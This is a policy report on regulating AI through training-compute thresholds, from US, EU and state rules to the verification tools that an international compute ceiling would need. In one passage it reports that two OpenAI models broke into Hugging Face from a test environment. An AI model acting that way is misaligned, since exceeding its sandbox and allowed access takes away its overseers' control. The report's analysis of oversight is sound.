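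Reporting was a light burden for companies that could afford a training run of 10²⁶ operations. BIS expected all the companies together to spend 5,000 hours a year on the reports. For 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or eight weeks of one person's work.

*Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (Omaar, 2024), written for the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, argued against using computing thresholds to decide who must report.

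BIS never issued a final rule. On 20 January 2025, about a year after the survey, President Trump revoked Biden's order and dozens of others, and told his advisers to review what agencies had done under them (White House, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, 2025). The main threshold had barely begun to matter by then, because models that analysts believe exceeded 10²⁶ operations, such as Grok 4, were released only later in 2025.

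Trump's list did not include the older order that gives the Commerce Department its survey powers under the Defense Production Act. As long as Congress keeps those powers in force, a later president could require the reports again as quickly as Biden did, and a successor could end the requirement just as quickly.

### Voluntary testing instead

The US government now relies on companies' cooperation. By 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined OpenAI and Anthropic in letting the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, examine their models before release. The Next Web reports that the arrangement has no basis in statute and gives the government no power to block a release. Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2026 expands this kind of oversight for the most advanced models but does not introduce licensing or compulsory clearance, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling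 Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

Officials can learn more about a model by trying it out themselves than by reading the company's account of its tests. But testing a nearly finished model doesn't show them which large runs are about to begin or where the clusters are. Companies can also withdraw, though Axios reports that they feel considerable pressure to keep the government happy.

### The European threshold

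The EU's AI Act has two compute thresholds. Under the first, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its developer used more than 10²³ FLOP to train it and it can generate language, images or video, according to the European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. A large model that can only transcribe speech does not count, as PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* explains. The provider of a general-purpose model, meaning the company that puts it on the market, must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

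The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is among the most capable and therefore poses "systemic risk". Its provider must then also evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. A provider may argue that a model above the threshold does not pose systemic risk, and the European Commission may designate a model below it as one that does. The Commission's *General FAQ* stresses that its guidelines on these rules are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act.

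The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching 10²⁵ FLOP or of learning that it will. The second condition matters more because a large cluster can reach the threshold quickly. A cluster of 20,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed reaches 10²⁵ FLOP in about a week, so a provider that waited until then and used its full two weeks would notify about three weeks into the run. The Commission reasons that developers must reserve computing power long before they start training, so they can predict that they will cross the threshold. On that reading, the duty to notify often begins before training does.

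PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that the notification must state the estimated compute and how it was estimated. The cumulative total includes the main training run, fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data, but not the compute used to answer customers later. An annex to the European Commission's guidelines (2025) explains how providers can calculate the total from either their hardware use or the model's design. The Commission accepts an error of up to 30%.

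### Estimating a training run

The second method usually relies on a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Processing each token of training text takes one multiplication and one addition for each parameter (one of the model's internal numbers). Working out how to adjust each parameter then takes about four more operations.

Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

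6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is almost four times the EU threshold. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, but it is a "mixture of experts", which sends each token through only part of the model. About 37 billion parameters are active at a time, and DeepSeek reported 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

V3's training compute is therefore a third of the threshold. Someone who mistakenly counted all 671 billion parameters would get 6 × 10²⁵, far above it, so a regulator has to know a model's design as well as its size.

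The hardware method provides a check on the estimate for V3. The 2.788 million H800-hours that DeepSeek disclosed would have yielded 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP at full 8-bit speed, so the chips would have had to average half that speed for V3 to cross the EU threshold. The estimate above implies that they averaged about a sixth of it, which is plausible for a run that did some of its calculations in slower formats. V3 stays below the threshold even with the 50% that ChinaTalk adds to the disclosed hours.

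### Enforcement since August 2026

Providers of new models have had these duties since 2 August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not penalise violations. Since 2 August 2026 its AI Office can demand documents, run its own evaluations, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The maximum fine for providers of general-purpose models is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In extreme cases the Commission can have a model withdrawn from the market.

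The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* explain that models put on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. This cut-off may give more time to a model that took more compute to train. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, so it gets the extra time if xAI had put it on the EU market before the cut-off. OpenAI released GPT-5 in the first week of August and got no extra time, although GPT-5 probably took far less training compute.

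The AI Office used its new powers within weeks to send its first formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The Mondaq article describes two sets of requests. In one, the Office asked developers, including some of the most advanced, about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the Office.

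Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that in October the European Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. The Commission has not named the companies that received its requests, and receiving one does not mean that a company broke the law.

Neither set is known to concern a missing or late notification under the 10²⁵ threshold. No company's notification, and no dispute over a compute figure, has appeared in public accounts of these first months. Every provider may have notified on time, or the Commission may be dealing with problems in private. The missing data summaries are a reason not to assume perfect compliance. Dozens of companies seem to have failed to publish one even though anyone can check for it on their websites, while nobody outside the Commission can see whether a notification has arrived.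 However, many of those companies may be small developers far below 10²⁵ FLOP, and large ones have more lawyers and more to lose.

The Commission also learns from a notification only that a powerful model exists. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face from a test environment. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post, according to the Chinese business news service Yicai. The Commission's enforcement powers began only in August.

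In September, a Commission spokesman asked about the incidents with OpenAI's agents said the Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore". But the Commission would not comment on which versions of the models were available in the EU (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). It may have known and kept quiet to protect the companies' secrets.

### State laws in the US

American states have filled part of the gap that the revocation left. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for fine-tuning and other later changes. They must publish a report when they release such a model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and send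 the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

Amendments brought New York's RAISE Act close to California's law. It uses the same compute threshold and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Its main duties begin on 1 January 2027. Illinois legislators have also pursued a measure, SB 315, so developers may face a third set of state duties.

| Rule | Training threshold | Main duties | Status in early December 2026 |
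|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ (10²³ for biological data) | Report plans, security and test results | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce risks | Applies since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Publish safety information, report incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Publish safety information, report incidents | Main duties begin in January 2027 |

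California and New York use a compute threshold to decide which developers their laws cover, but neither state requires a company to announce a large training run in advance. If a run goes smoothly, state officials may learn of it when the public does. The laws therefore give officials less warning of dangerous training than Biden's 2023 order did, though they give the public information that the order kept secret.

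### Does the threshold catch the right models?

Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the middle of 2025. Applying the two thresholds to models whose compute analysts have estimated gives mixed results:

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10²⁵ (EU)? | Above 10²⁶ (California)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ (speculative) | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | Yes | No |
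| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | No | No |

The EU threshold covers GPT-4 but not the much more capable Kimi K2.5. If the Commission thinks Kimi K2.5 is dangerous, it has to designate the model on its own initiative, because the provider has no duty to notify the Commission.

The higher threshold may also have missed GPT-5. Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, released earlier that year. OpenAI seems to have put more effort into the later stages of training, where it could improve a smaller model faster. GPT-5 was one of the best models in the world when it came out, but if Epoch AI's speculative estimate is right, its training compute did not reach 10²⁶. California's law would still cover OpenAI if any of its other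 models had crossed the threshold, but the duty to publish a report on each new large model might not apply to a model like GPT-5.

The thresholds do not count the compute spent on running a model. A model with 37 billion active parameters needs about two operations per parameter for each token it generates, or 74 billion FLOP. A direct answer of 500 tokens takes 3.7 × 10¹³ FLOP. If the model first works through the problem in 50,000 tokens of notes, it uses a hundred times as much compute and may solve problems that it would otherwise fail, but its training compute is the same. A regulator that looks only at training compute would therefore treat a quick chatbot and a system of many agents working for days as equally powerful if both use the same model.

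### First filter or poor proxy?

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend thresholds as a first filter. They think training compute should be used to identify the models that deserve a closer look, and tests of what those models can do should then determine which safety measures they need. They accept that compute is an imprecise sign of danger, but a developer can calculate it with almost no effort before training begins, when there is no model to test. A threshold also spares the great majority of developers, whose training runs fall far below it.

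Sara Hooker, who then led the AI company Cohere's research lab, argues the opposite in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too much to support a fixed threshold, and she sees no scientific basis for choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶. Smaller models keep overtaking larger ones as data and training methods improve. If governments use thresholds at all, she recommends adjusting them as the state of the art advances and combining compute with other measures of risk. Cohere competed with much larger developers, so it had an interest in how the rules defined a dangerous model, but Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 have since borne out much of her argument.

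Treating thresholds as a first filter is a good answer to the complaint that they catch harmless models, provided that being caught places little burden on developers. Biden's order required only reports from developers above its threshold. In the EU, a provider above the threshold takes on all the duties for systemic risk unless it persuades the Commission that it should not, so the EU threshold does more than select models for a closer look.

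The complaint that thresholds miss dangerous models is harder to answer, because a model below the threshold never reaches the later test. The EU can partly address this by designating smaller models, and a panel of 60 independent experts advises its AI Office. But officials would first have to notice such a model, probably after its release, when an open-weight model can no longer be recalled.

The threshold is hard to update. Improvements in training methods are a reason to lower it, so that it still covers efficient models, but more developers can now afford 10²⁵ FLOP, so regulators may need to raise it to avoid being swamped. In the 1990s, American officials mainly faced pressure to raise their limits on computer exports, and they did so repeatedly. Raising the training compute threshold in the same way would let more models like Kimi K2.5 fall below it.

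Compute is a poor measure of how dangerous a finished model is, as Hooker argues, but nothing else gives a government notice before training starts, as Heim and Koessler argue. A law that required only a short notification above a low compute threshold, and made stricter duties depend on tests, would meet most of both objections. None of the laws in the table does quite this.

### Can anyone check the figure?

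Outsiders can check parts of the training compute figure for an open-weight model. Anyone who downloads Llama 3.1 can count its 405 billion parameters, but they have to rely on Meta for the number of training tokens. They can still work out how wrong Meta's number would have to be to change whether training exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP. A model of that size crosses that threshold after 4.1 trillion tokens, about a quarter of what Meta reported. DeepSeek-V3 would have needed 45 trillion, three times what DeepSeek reported. For a closed model such as GPT-5, neither number is public, which is why Epoch AI calls its estimate speculative.

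Knowing a developer's hardware helps less when a training run is close to the notification threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Suppose a company ran 10,000 H100s for 30 days using 16-bit numbers. If the chips achieved 35% of their peak speed, the run took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the company doesn't have to notify the Commission. If they achieved 45%, it took 1.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the company does have to. Both rates are ordinary, and nobody can tell which is correct without the company's own logs. Both totals differ from the threshold by less than the Commission's 30% margin of error.

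The AI Office can demand those logs and can fine a company that supplies false or misleading information. It could compare the logs with a cloud provider's bills or with the number of chips the company bought. That should expose a careless false figure, and it makes lying risky for a company with many employees. The AI Office would have more trouble with a developer that owned its chips, kept consistent false records and described part of a large run as separate experiments. Ansari found that no government has an independent technical way to measure a training run. Checks built into the hardware might one day provide one.

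Until then, a correction is most likely to come from someone who worked on the model, because an engineer who had watched the run would have grounds to dispute a compute figure that a member of the public would usually lack. IAPS's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, the think tank's comments on the American rule, recommended a voluntary channel through which company staff and third parties could report to BIS. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that the EU now has a whistleblower tool for staff and separate channels for complaints from the public and from companies that build products on others' models.

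## Could the same tools enforce a limit on AI training everywhere?

The EU's AI Act requires developers to notify officials of an upcoming large training run, but the notification does not stop the run. Some researchers and campaigners want an international agreement that would stop all developers, including American ones, from training above a fixed amount of compute. They would enforce it largely with tools that export officials already use or have considered, such as chip records, inspections and checks built into hardware. Such a limit is much harder to enforce than an export control because it can tolerate far less evasion.

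### Keeping a rival behind and holding everyone below a ceiling

Export controls aim to keep a rival's compute well below one's own, so they can work despite some leakage. By ChinaTalk's figures, smuggled chips raised China's share of the world's AI compute from 7% to 9%, which weakened the American controls without defeating them. A ceiling, by contrast, is an absolute amount of training compute that no developer may exceed. If its supporters are right that one dangerous model could cause a catastrophe, one hidden project above the ceiling is enough to defeat its purpose, however few chips the project has compared with everyone else.

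The smuggled chips illustrate the difference. Epoch AI's central estimate of 660,000 H100e is about 3% of the world's stock. Suppose someone gathered them all in one place and ran them for 90 days at 40% of their peak speed on 16-bit numbers:

660,000 × (9.9 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP

That is twenty times a ceiling of 10²⁶. About 32,500 H100e, or 0.16% of the world's stock, could reach the ceiling in the same time. A government that could account for 99.8% of all AI chips might still miss enough for a forbidden training run.

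The smuggled chips are scattered because dealers sold many of them in small lots to companies, universities and data centres that compete with each other and mostly have their own uses for them. Chips in different cities are also of little use for a single training run, unless the developer uses methods that need little communication between sites. A government could buy or seize the chips and put them together, but it would then need to hide a very large building.

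### What would give a large site away

According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts. A site with 660,000 would need about 860 megawatts, more than the capacity of Amazon's campus in Indiana at the end of 2025, though newer chips would need less electricity for the same computing power. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, whose size Epoch AI estimated largely from satellite images, has only about an eighth as much computing power.

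Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimated that such methods fail for sites smaller than about 10,000 H100e, or 10 megawatts. A site of that size needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look odd on a building of only 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 H100e can use the same air-cooled units as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits into a 12-metre container. In one test, software for detecting data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts and none of the four below.

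Electricity records also become less useful for finding smaller sites. An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, which is few enough to visit, but a 100-kilowatt load could belong to any of millions of ordinary businesses.

Whether outsiders can enforce a limit therefore depends largely on how high it is. Of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, four set a hard limit: one at 10²⁴ FLOP, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷. The table shows how many H100e a developer would need to reach each limit, again assuming 40% of 16-bit peak speed.

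| Ceiling (FLOP) | H100e for a 90-day run | H100e for a one-year run | Could outsiders find the 90-day site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 325 | 80 | Very unlikely |
| 10²⁵ | 3,250 | 800 | Often not |
| 10²⁶ | 32,500 | 8,000 | Usually, unless someone hides it |
| 10²⁷ | 325,000 | 80,000 | Very probably |

Even under a ceiling of 10²⁶, a developer could stay below the satellite limit by training on 8,000 chips for a year. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out deliberately concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, although the larger ones would be difficult to hide. They warn that their 10,000 figure rests on a single analysis of public data, and intelligence agencies may do better.

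Informants could fill part of the gap. As an illustration, if each of 100 people who knew about a secret project had a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one did so would be 63%. If fear of punishment cut each person's chance to 0.1%, it would be under 10%. The value of whistleblowers therefore depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are, as Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) say in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. Small projects again have an advantage, because fewer people know about them.

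### Registries and inspections

Koopmanschap and Barten's scheme would track new chips from the factory, make sure that monitored sites obey the rules, and search for hidden chips. They think tracking and monitoring would still work under a low limit on training, but the search for hidden chips would fail first. If governments tracked all new chips, they would have to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement began.

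Seven of the eight proposals compared include a registry of where chips are. No government has one, but existing records suggest how complete it could be. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million H100-equivalents to the companies that own them. Some of the rest are known to be in China or with smaller owners, and Koopmanschap and Barten guess that on the order of a million are unaccounted for. That would be enough for about thirty simultaneous training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, each lasting 90 days. Even when the owner is known, the location may not be. Epoch AI's survey of large data centres had located only 15% of the chips, though it did not look for small sites.

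The registry would be most valuable if governments started it before agreeing on a ceiling. If the world's stock of AI compute tripled in the registry's first year, as it did in 2025, two-thirds of all compute would be on record by the end of that year, even if officials never traced an older chip.

Inspection has the best precedent. Ansari points to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors visit nuclear sites, but notes that these visits take a lot of labour. Inspection has worked less well for computers. The US supervised one Cray supercomputer in New Delhi, but couldn't supervise the many computers it exported in the 1990s. Since then, dummy servers have allegedly fooled inspectors.

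*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests permanent cameras and guarded perimeters if inspectors would visit too rarely to notice chips being removed. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would go further by gathering AI chips into a limited number of monitored sites. Inspectors could then stay on the premises, and if they could not establish what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. Anyone with a power meter could confirm the shutdown. But nobody has tried to gather the world's chips in this way, and none of the other seven proposals includes this measure.

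### Checking what declared chips are doing

An inspector who has found the chips still needs to know whether they are training a forbidden model or serving customers. The earlier cases offer little help, because owners soon bypassed Nvidia's mining limiter, and the American and European reporting rules rely on figures from the developers themselves.

One proposal is to audit the declared work. The operator lists its training runs, and inspectors repeat randomly chosen pieces of them on computers that both sides trust. If the results match, the declared run was real. The inspectors then add up the compute used by all the declared work and compare it with what the site could have supplied. The weak point, as with the EU's threshold, is estimating what share of their peak speed the chips achieved. At a site with 100,000 H100s, the difference between running at 35% and 45% of peak speed for 90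 days is about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 80% of a 10²⁶ FLOP ceiling. Baker and colleagues list better estimates of achievable speed among the problems researchers still have to solve.

Power use might reveal training more directly. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 and distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy, including on models new to their software. When they disguised the training in four ways, an improved detector still caught at least 99% of it for three of the four disguises. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded the power use of permitted work and flagged anything that didn't match, which caught all 188 hidden bursts of training in his test. This method works only if the original recording is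 sound, because an operator who corrupts it could keep the monitor from detecting training without setting off an alarm.

Both experiments used one chip, but a treaty inspector is more likely to have a meter on the cable into the building. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, wrote software to follow this rhythm as it drifts. The software detected at least 96% of training runs that nobody tried to hide, with false alarms in 1% of five-minute samples. Against the best disguise they found, it detected 87% of runs over a day. In small experiments, a developer using the disguise needed roughly two to four times as much compute to get an equally good model.

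In a simulated data centre, the daily false-alarm rate was 0.1%. At that rate, inspectors watching 1,000 large sites would get about one false alarm a day, which seems manageable. The rate could differ at a real site, which may run other jobs with a similar rhythm. In April 2026 Ansari could find no published study of how often power monitoring raises false alarms. Nobody has published a test at a working data centre whose operator was trying to cheat.

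*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the data that enters and leaves a cluster, as evidence of what it did. Like the power meters, this method doesn't cover undeclared chips. Baker and colleagues expect that operators could evade checks placed on or around chips until much more research is done. They consider interviews and whistleblower programmes closer to ready, but less certain to work.

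### What changes when both sides agree

Under an export control, the buyer wants the chips and has a strong reason to mislead the seller. This would partly change if China signed an agreement. Chinese customs would have its own rule to enforce against smugglers, and Chinese law would require data centres to admit inspectors. Refusing an inspection could itself count as a violation, as it can under nuclear agreements. Avellar and Grunewald think their near-term checks on exported chips could also help monitor such an agreement.

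The US would have to accept the same treatment. By Epoch AI's estimate, 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up there, so most of the inspectors' work would be in American data centres, next to the models and code that American companies guard most closely. Baker and colleagues propose devices that both governments have examined and that report only whether the rules were kept. Each government would have to believe that the other had not tampered with them. China's suspicions about the H20 suggest how hard that would be. Koopmanschap and Barten do not discuss how the US and China would check each other, so their fairly hopeful view of tracking and monitoring assumes this problem has been solved.

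American control over supply would also be less useful. Huawei's expected output for 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, could support 27 training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at once, and none of those chips would need to pass through Nvidia or TSMC. China would have to let inspectors into SMIC's factories and those of Chinese memory makers. There are few such factories, and ASML knows how many lithography machines it has sold to China, so inspectors could roughly estimate the most these factories can produce. A secret plant for advanced chips is unlikely for now because the work is so large and complex. But each time China replaces a foreign supplier, inspectors lose a record they could have used, and the export controls have encouraged China to do this.

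### How much political will there is

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of the leading American AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. The letter, which thezvi reproduces in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, soon had 1,224 signatures, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it.

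The letter is good evidence that many people in the industry want the option of slowing down and do not think one company or country can do it alone. It does not show support for a ceiling, since the signers did not call for a stop or a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. They also wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to set the pace (quoted in Fortune, 2026), and this is consistent with the state of the research.

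The US and China have agreed on much less. When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments decided to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to China's account in Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks might cover AI agents that escape control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups (Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). In November he said the two sides would also share testing methods (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). None of these steps involves counting chips or limiting training.

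Even for the incident channel, neither government had said by 17 November who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Both governments would also need domestic rules requiring companies to report incidents to them first, according to the consultant Paul Triolo in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

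That month in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the meeting includes the commitment, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and nobody has explained how either side would check it. Trump has reportedly said that both leaders want regulations, but at the APEC summit in Shenzhen he rejected "any form of globalist regulation". McGuire, the former US official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that the relationship allows, because China is near enough to the US in AI to believe that it can catch up. Under a limit on training, the US would have to stop advancing while China gave up trying to catch up, and both would have to rely on inspections that do not yet exist.

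### Cheaper training

Many sceptics doubt that China would keep its word. When asked about pausing dangerous AI development, Vice President JD Vance said he did not know, because China might carry on. Better verification would at least partly answer that objection, but it would not address the fact that the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling.

Kimi K2.5, for example, matched Grok 4 within six months using little more than 1% of the training compute. By Epoch AI's rough figures, a ceiling of 10²⁶ would have stopped Grok 4 but allowed Kimi K2.5, which about 1,900 H100e could have trained in 90 days. xAI may have used its compute unusually inefficiently, so this comparison probably overstates how fast compute requirements normally fall. But even if the compute needed for a given ability fell only threefold a year, the ceiling would have to drop to about 10²⁵ within roughly two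 years to keep covering the same abilities. The smallest site that could break it would then have 3,250 chips instead of 32,500, and satellites could not reliably find a site that small. Koopmanschap and Barten add that their analysis does not cover new training methods that may let developers spread a run over distant sites or use ordinary graphics cards.

Supporters can reply that a ceiling would itself slow this decline. Developers discover better methods partly through experiments on large clusters, and a ceiling would leave fewer large models to distil. Nobody has measured how much progress in methods depends on large training runs, so the size of this effect is unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten mention bans on some research as another way to slow the decline, but did not study such bans.

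Governments would also have to keep lowering the limit while companies asked them to raise it. In the 1990s, American officials gave in to similar requests to raise limits on computer exports.
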